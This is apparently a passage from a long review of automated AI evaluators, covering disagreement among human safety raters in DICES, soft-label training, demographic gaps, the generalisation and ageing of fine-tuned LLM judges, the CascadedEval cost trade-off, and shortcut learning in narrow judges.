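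A shared misunderstanding could explain part of it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) trained a separate model on each DICES-350 rater's labels to find out what that person reacted to, and found that raters had judged the whole conversation instead of the last reply. Since the users were trying to provoke the chatbot, this mistake could make a harmless reply look unsafe.

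The level of agreement within ethnic groups also differed between groups, and the ranking depends on the measure. White raters gave the same answer as each other most often, but Latine raters agreed most after correction for chance. Chance may account for part of the white raters' agreement, since an earlier analysis that Movva and colleagues cite found that white men were more likely to rate conversations safe.

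Google's safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. An evaluator that copied the experts perfectly would therefore be 66% accurate when measured against the crowd's majority. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* links these disagreements to the structure and content of the conversations and to the reasons raters gave. It argues for using the crowd's disagreement instead of treating the expert label as the only truth.

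### Majority, average and distribution

Suppose 60 of 100 people rate reply A safe and 40 rate it unsafe. The table adds two more invented replies. In the average, "safe" counts as 0, "unsure" as 0.5 and "unsafe" as 1.

| Reply | Safe | Unsure | Unsafe | Majority label | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 40 | Safe | 0.40 |
| B | 98 | 0 | 2 | Safe | 0.02 |
| C | 20 | 80 | 0 | Unsure | 0.40 |

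By majority label, A and B are identical, although 40 people object to A and only two to B. An evaluator trained on majorities learns nothing about those 40. If *q* is its predicted probability of "unsafe", its cross-entropy loss on A is −log(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* is 0. Training on all 100 ratings instead gives

−0.4 log *q* − 0.6 log(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *q* is 0.4. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for this method, known as soft-label training, on the grounds that disagreement often reflects real differences in perception.

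The same problem affects validation. An evaluator that gives A a 2% probability of being unsafe agrees with the majority label but is 38 points below the average rating of 40%. A developer who wants to flag every reply that at least a quarter of users would find unsafe needs to validate the evaluator against the average rating.

The average still can't distinguish A, which divides people, from C, which leaves most of them unsure, but the full distribution can. Total variation is one way to compare two distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For A and C, it is ½ × (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.4), or 0.8. If raters can answer only "safe" or "unsafe", the average already determines the whole distribution, so using the full distribution helps mainly when there is an "unsure" option or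 a severity scale.

None of the three targets shows who objected. If half of the raters are women, the 40 objections to A could come from 20 women and 20 men, or from 40 women and no men. Detecting the second case requires separate results for each group.

### GPT-4 beside a typical rater

Movva and colleagues used the average rating of 112 raters as their target. They had five general-purpose judges score the DICES-350 conversations from 1 to 5 and converted the scores to "safe" or "unsafe". The table shows how well selected judges and human raters correlated with that average.

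| Rater | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average of three random people | 0.72 |
| GPT-4, with written analysis first | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, rating only | 0.58 |
| Median person | 0.51 |
| GPT-4, rating only | 0.47 |

With the better prompt, GPT-4 matched the average rating more closely than about 80% of the raters. But the prompt mattered a great deal, and only three of the ten combinations of model and prompt beat the median rater.

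The judge and the raters also have different tasks in this comparison. Each DICES rater gives their own opinion, which can differ from the average for good reasons. GPT-4's higher correlation shows that it approximates the average rating better than a typical single rater does, but not that it judges safety better. Three raters together still did clearly better than GPT-4.

GPT-4 disagreed with most human raters on 48 of the 350 conversations. It rated 27 replies as safe that most raters found unsafe, and 17 of these were bland responses to requests for medical, legal, financial or personal advice. The other 21 were replies that GPT-4 rated as unsafe but most raters found safe. In 15 of them, the chatbot had made a biased statement, such as a positive stereotype, or failed to condemn a hateful one. A different prompt might reduce both kinds of disagreement, because the prompt defines what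 counts as unsafe.

### Differences between groups

Movva and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4 matched some of ten race-gender groups better than others. They shuffled the raters' demographic labels 5,000 times and recalculated each group's correlation with GPT-4 to see how much it would vary if group membership didn't matter. All ten real correlations fell within the 99% range that shuffling produced for their group.

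GPT-4 may still represent some groups better than others. The range for Latina women was 0.44 to 0.64, so the test could easily have missed a meaningful difference. Individuals within a group also varied about as much as the whole pool did. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) reports similar results for offensive text, where demographic identity alone didn't consistently explain how well models matched raters.

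In another test, GPT-4 had to pick which of two groups of raters had found a conversation less safe. Its answers were almost uncorrelated with the real differences between white raters and Black, Asian or Latine raters.

A 2026 test by Omar and colleagues gives a less reassuring result. It replaces one human label with a model's and checks whether agreement falls too far. With their best prompts, four general-purpose judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model Gemma 3 12B) passed as substitutes for a rater from the whole DICES-350 pool. The researchers then repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latine raters.

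The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Too little data leads to a finding of no difference in Movva and colleagues' study, which looked for evidence of a difference, but to a fail under Omar and colleagues' test, which requires evidence that the loss is small. Latine raters also agreed with each other more than other groups did, which may make it harder for a model to replace one of them without lowering agreement.

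Telling a model which demographic group to represent can improve its agreement with that group's safety ratings. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model rated the safety of images. Its average tau with the ratings of specific demographic groups was 0.024 without information about the group and 0.23 with it, though the improvement was inconsistent.

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of a group would find an online comment toxic. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's yes-or-no ratings. That is a fairly low bar, because if 40% of a group objects to a comment, the average of four ratings has a typical error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 4), or about 24 percentage points. Letting models reason first could make their estimates worse, because they applied a definition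 of toxicity instead of predicting people's reactions.

### Training on the ratings themselves

The judges above rely on prompts, but a specialised evaluator can learn the distribution of human ratings from examples. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) tests this on 9,553 online comments, each rated by five people for the severity of cyberbullying. A model trained on the distribution of the five ratings had lower error than baselines given the same calibration on all three measures: the Brier score, the log score and total variation.

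For example, raters split two to three between two severity levels on a comment that told someone to "lay off the haterade". The baseline put most of its probability on one level, while the distribution-trained model roughly matched the split. The error rate on contested comments was still 1.9 times that on clear ones.

These are single comments, so the result may not carry over to chatbot replies that depend on context. DICES makes it possible to train on conversations, and *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) uses the DICES rating distributions with open pre-trained models. Five ratings per item also give only a rough guide to public opinion. When 40% of people object to a reply, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least three of five raters will object, even though most people do not.

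### Two checks with almost no disagreement

Some recent validations report far higher agreement than DICES. The choice of items can partly explain this. Two randomly chosen raters would agree about 96% of the time on replies like B, but only 52% of the time on replies like A, so a test made up of clear cases produces high agreement even if people are deeply divided on other cases. Raters may also agree more if they see a proposed label, because some will simply accept it.

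Both effects probably apply to *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026). Its guard model adds a warning and an explanation to a risky request before the chatbot answers, rather than blocking the request. To check the guard's dataset, two computer-science students each reviewed 128 items. One agreed with every label, and the other disagreed with one.

The students saw each item's existing label and explanation, and judged whether the label was correct and matched the explanation. GPT-4o-mini had already removed items whose labels and explanations didn't match. Many of the remaining items were also easy, since about 40% of the training examples come from ordinary collections, such as maths problems and general-knowledge questions, that hardly anyone would call harmful. The check shows that obvious labelling mistakes are rare, but not that people would independently choose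 the same labels.

In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) ran a stricter check on synthetic spoken dialogues. GPT-4o rewrote one turn of a safe dialogue to make it unsafe in a specified category and at one of five severity levels, and a speech model converted the new turn to speech. Five raters judged 60 safe and 100 unsafe dialogues without knowing the intended labels or which turn had changed. Their average kappa with the intended labels was 0.84, and their alpha with each other was 0.85.

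The way the researchers made the dialogues can explain this result, but seeing the labels can't. Raters detected every unsafe dialogue at the third severity level or above, and flagged 90% of those at the first level, which GPT-4o's instructions described as "barely noticeable" negativity. The raters had received the same definitions of the categories and severity levels as GPT-4o. Llama Guard had also filtered the source dialogues, which would have removed some borderline cases from the safe set.

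The raters still called 15% of the safe dialogues unsafe. These errors would matter more in a sample with fewer unsafe dialogues, which made up 62.5% of this one. If only 5% were unsafe and the raters made errors at the same rates, kappa would fall from 0.84 to about 0.35.

*AICompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for companion chatbots, shows another way that labels can move closer to a model's judgments. One annotator labelled the conversations independently, and those labels agreed with the combined verdict of six models at a kappa of 0.59. The annotator then revised the labels while able to see the models' predictions. Models may therefore look more accurate against the final labels than they would have against the original ones.

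*Paved with True Intents* (2026) selected difficult prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified. On 225 prompts with at least two independent human ratings, kappa was 0.55. Training on the new human labels instead of the original WildGuard labels still raised average F1 from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding people's descriptions of what each user wanted raised it to 0.822.

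## Fine-tuned evaluators tested outside their training task

Guard models and faithfulness checkers each perform one narrow task. Other developers have fine-tuned open models to judge the overall quality of a chatbot's response to any request, as a private alternative to GPT-4. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four of these judges on one another's test sets. The published version, by Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025), adds experiments.

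JudgeLM and PandaLM compare two responses. Prometheus gives a single response a score from 1 to 5, and Auto-J can do either. The table's first three columns show how often each judge gave the correct verdict on a pair of responses, and the last shows the correlation between its scores for single responses and the reference scores.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
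|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| Prometheus, scoring each response separately | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

Accuracy dropped most when the test format differed from the training format. Prometheus did very badly when given two responses at once, but its accuracy on JudgeLM's test more than doubled when the researchers had it score each response separately and compared the scores. When the format stayed the same, the drops were often smaller, and Auto-J even beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test.

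The labels for JudgeLM's and Prometheus's tests came from GPT-4, so high scores there show agreement with GPT-4 and not necessarily with people.

The fine-tuned judges also tended to choose polished responses over correct ones. The LLMBar benchmark has four difficult sets of response pairs in which the wrong response is more fluent or detailed than the right one. On these sets, the judges chose correctly 17% to 47% of the time, compared with 64% to 77% for GPT-4 and 50% for random guessing.

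### Changing the prompt

Huang and colleagues then gave the judges more specific tasks. On detecting summaries with invented information, GPT-4 was 72.0% accurate and Auto-J only 53.1%, even though the researchers had searched for the best threshold for Auto-J's scores. Naming the task in the prompt made little difference, as Auto-J scored 53.5% with its original prompt, which didn't mention factual accuracy. The results were similar for questions, dialogues and toxic messages, where naming the task also had little effect.

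The researchers concluded that the judges had lost their general ability to follow instructions. However, in one of their tests, a prompt about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy at choosing the safer of two responses from 71.8% to 86.9%, which is evidence against that conclusion.

Asking for reasoning before the verdict didn't help either, because JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their usual output format. Huang and colleagues also retrained JudgeLM to reason first, using explanations written by OpenAI's o1, but accuracy on JudgeLM's own test fell from 82.7% to 78.0%.

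Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%. GPT-4's accuracy also fell, from 75.8% to 64.9%, so the examples themselves may have been partly at fault.

### Evidence that the judges work as classifiers

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on one task turns a language model into a task-specific classifier. To test this, they trained new judges on each of the four datasets. These included Vicuna 7B, a general model that generates its verdict as text, and a DeBERTa classifier about 20 times smaller, which can only output a label or score.

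| Model | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 82.4% | 72.4% | 47.6% | 0.826 |
| DeBERTa | 81.3% | 72.3% | 31.7% | 0.835 |

DeBERTa did about as well as Vicuna on three of the four tests. It failed on Auto-J's test, probably because many items there exceed its 512-token limit. On PandaLM's test, its accuracy equalled Vicuna's but its F1 was nine points lower, which suggests that it handled the less common verdicts worse.

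The two models also made similar judgments. On JudgeLM's test, the F1 between their verdicts was 83, compared with 65 between either model and GPT-4. On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated at 0.95 with each other and at about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

This is good evidence that the larger model's language skills added little on familiar items, but weaker evidence that the two models work in the same way, since any two accurate models trained on the same labels will tend to agree. On LLMBar's four difficult sets, a DeBERTa judge outscored all four released judges but still did worse than guessing on three of the sets.

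### CascadedEval and the cost of a second opinion

The 2024 version of the study proposes a remedy called CascadedEval, which the published version leaves out. In this method, the fine-tuned judge evaluates every item, and GPT-4 re-evaluates those the judge was least confident about.

The method measures confidence by entropy, which is low when the judge puts most of its probability on a few words:

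*H* = −(1/*T*) Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>v</sub> *p*<sub>t</sub>(*v*) log *p*<sub>t</sub>(*v*),

where *T* is the length of the output and *p*<sub>t</sub>(*v*) is the probability of word *v* at position *t*. For a one-word verdict with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, *H* is 0.20. With 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.67. CascadedEval then subtracts the entropy of the original model, before fine-tuning, to isolate the confidence that came from the training.

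With JudgeLM as the first judge on PandaLM's test, the published percentages imply these results for every 1,000 items:

| Items | JudgeLM correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 500 most confident | 399 | 406 |
| 500 least confident | 283 | 352 |
| All 1,000 | 682 | 758 |

GPT-4 was only slightly better than JudgeLM on the half where JudgeLM was more confident. Using JudgeLM for that half and GPT-4 for the other gives 751 correct verdicts, seven fewer than GPT-4 alone, for half the API cost.

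The total saving is a little smaller because the small models also cost money to run. If GPT-4 costs $10 per 1,000 items and each small model costs $0.20, CascadedEval costs $5 for GPT-4 plus $0.40 for the two small models, which saves 46%. If the large model were only 12 times as expensive as the small one, as DeepSeek-V3.2 was compared with FaithLens, the saving would fall to 33%. Developers could also leave out the original model, because the judge's entropy alone identified reliable verdicts almost as well.

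CascadedEval also worked on less familiar material, raising JudgeLM's accuracy on the safety comparisons from 82.8% to 96.4%, close to GPT-4's 98.8%. But the method depends on the judge being less confident when it is wrong, which isn't true of every evaluator. Gemma, one of the prompted relevance judges discussed earlier, was almost equally confident in its correct and incorrect acceptances.

### What fine-tuning changes inside a summary judge

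In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) examined the internal workings of two fine-tuned judges, Themis and a later 7B version of Prometheus, as they rated news summaries from 1 to 5. Both models have 32 layers. In each layer, attention moves information between words, and an MLP processes the information at each position.

GPT-4o inserted one error into each summary, such as a swapped name or a wrong verb tense. The researchers ran the judge on the clean and damaged versions, then copied part of its internal state from the clean run into the damaged one. The effect of a copied part is

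(patched − damaged) / (clean − damaged),

where each term is the judge's output, such as its expected rating. If the clean summary gets a 4, the damaged one gets a 2, and copying one part raises the damaged summary's rating to 3.5, that part accounts for 0.75 of the difference.

In both judges, attention in roughly the first half of the layers compared the text and passed information about the error to the final position. The later MLPs turned that information into a rating, which became readable at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus.

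Themis was built from Llama 3 8B, which already had much of this structure. The later MLPs had about the same average effect in both models (0.131 in Llama and 0.125 in Themis). Fine-tuning reduced the effect of the early MLPs at the final position from 0.056 to 0.010 and made the rating readable two layers earlier. Themis also changed its rating in response to errors much more often than Llama did.

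Fine-tuning thus seems to have adapted an existing ability to compare a summary with its source. Themis also rated summaries with swapped names 2 and those with wrong tenses 4, so its ratings of these summaries didn't depend only on how polished they were. However, Vasava and Jiang analysed only cases where the rating changed, so they left out errors that the judges missed. They also compared only one judge with its original model, and tested neither judge on a task other than summarisation.

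### How evaluators age

A fine-tuned evaluator stays the same while the models it evaluates improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects judging, using competition maths problems. They trained judges on answers from either older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, or newer ones, which solved 42% to 50%.

Each test item pairs a right and a wrong answer from the same model. The judge has to pick the right one whichever is shown first, so guessing on both orders would score 25%. The table averages published results for three base models, each trained in three ways, on problems that weren't in the training data.

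| Judges | Older models' answers | Newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuned on older models' answers | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Fine-tuned on newer models' answers | 53.4% | 55.0% |

Judges trained on older answers do worse on newer ones, as Singh and colleagues emphasise, but untrained models dropped by almost as much, which suggests that the newer models' mistakes are harder to spot. Comparing the outdated judges with retrained ones gives a better measure of ageing. On newer answers, the outdated judges scored 4.1 points below the retrained ones, though still far above the untrained models. Retraining lowered scores on older answers by only about one point.

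The benefit of retraining ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points. According to the paper's text, its largest judge, with 24 billion parameters, gained the most, but the detailed results show the largest gain for an 8-billion-parameter judge. These results therefore give little support to the claim that larger judges benefit more.

Updating an old judge with further training on newer answers worked less well than training a new one on them from scratch. For the three base models, updating added 3.3, 0 and 0.7 points on the newer answers, while training from scratch added 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4. The update used one pass through the new data instead of three.

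Unfamiliar questions affected the judges' scores slightly more than answers from newer models did. Judges trained on newer answers averaged 60.1% on fresh answers to problems from their training data, but 55.0% on new problems. The untrained models scored 31.6% on both, so the new problems weren't harder in themselves. Both effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Judges trained on older answers scored 2.7 points lower than the retrained judges on newer answers, and new questions lowered the retrained judges' scores by 3 points. Retraining also slightly improved scores on older answers there, instead of lowering them.

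### Broader training

Training on more tasks can make a judge more flexible, but the number of tasks may matter less than the variety of their formats. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained image judges on six tasks, all with yes-or-no questions about a single image. They then tested the judges on choosing the safer of two images.

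| Judge | F1 on choosing the safer image |
|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 73.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on six tasks | 49.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on six tasks | 82.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the judge worse in the new format, even though its training included image safety. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts reached after written reasoning, improved its performance there. Wu and colleagues didn't report this test for judges trained on a single task, so the gain may come from the training method rather than the range of tasks.

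On the single-image safety test, the flexible judge scored 85.2, lower than the 90.3 scored by a judge fine-tuned only for that task.

Ordinary fine-tuning can still produce a broadly useful judge if the data is varied enough. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) used a form of ordinary fine-tuning to train a 20-billion-parameter judge on 2.5 million examples in five evaluation formats, including comparing answers, scoring single answers and checking individual steps. The judge outperformed specialised judges with more than 70 billion parameters.

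Results still vary between tests. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Skywork-Critic, a 70-billion-parameter judge, scored 90.5% on one benchmark of response pairs but 65.8% on a harder one. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a general model of the same size, had a better average rank across four benchmarks than any of the eight existing specialised judges.

The researchers' own 14-billion-parameter judge did better than all of these. Training a LoRA adapter on 200 to 500 labelled examples similar to each benchmark added another 1 to 3.5 points. A developer who needs a judge for one new subject may find this more practical than trying to cover every subject in advance.

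### Which findings apply to an evaluator with one task

The failures on new formats and prompts matter little for an evaluator with one fixed task. A faithfulness checker is not used to choose between two chatbot answers. It is an advantage if a small classifier can learn the task as well as a large model. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, for example, the guard model Granite Guardian beat a general model of similar size in four of the six categories within its intended use.

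Ageing is still a concern, because a checker trained on one generation of summaries may miss subtler errors in the next. The effect could be quite different in size from that in the maths tests, since a faithfulness checker is given the source text, whereas a maths judge has to work out the answer. Checkers can also perform poorly on unfamiliar material within the same task, as MiniCheck's uneven results showed.

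Evaluators fine-tuned for a narrow task can also learn shortcuts. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) fine-tuned four judges to find the step where an AI agent went wrong. They scored 99.7% to 100% on the original test, 41 points above GPT-4.1. But in that data, a recognisable boundary in the text coincided with the error. When the researchers added text that shifted the boundary, the judges lost between 31 and 99 points. Before fine-tuning, one of the underlying models lost only 4.5 points under the same change. Ordinary held-out items would not have revealed the problem, because they contain the same shortcut as the training data.
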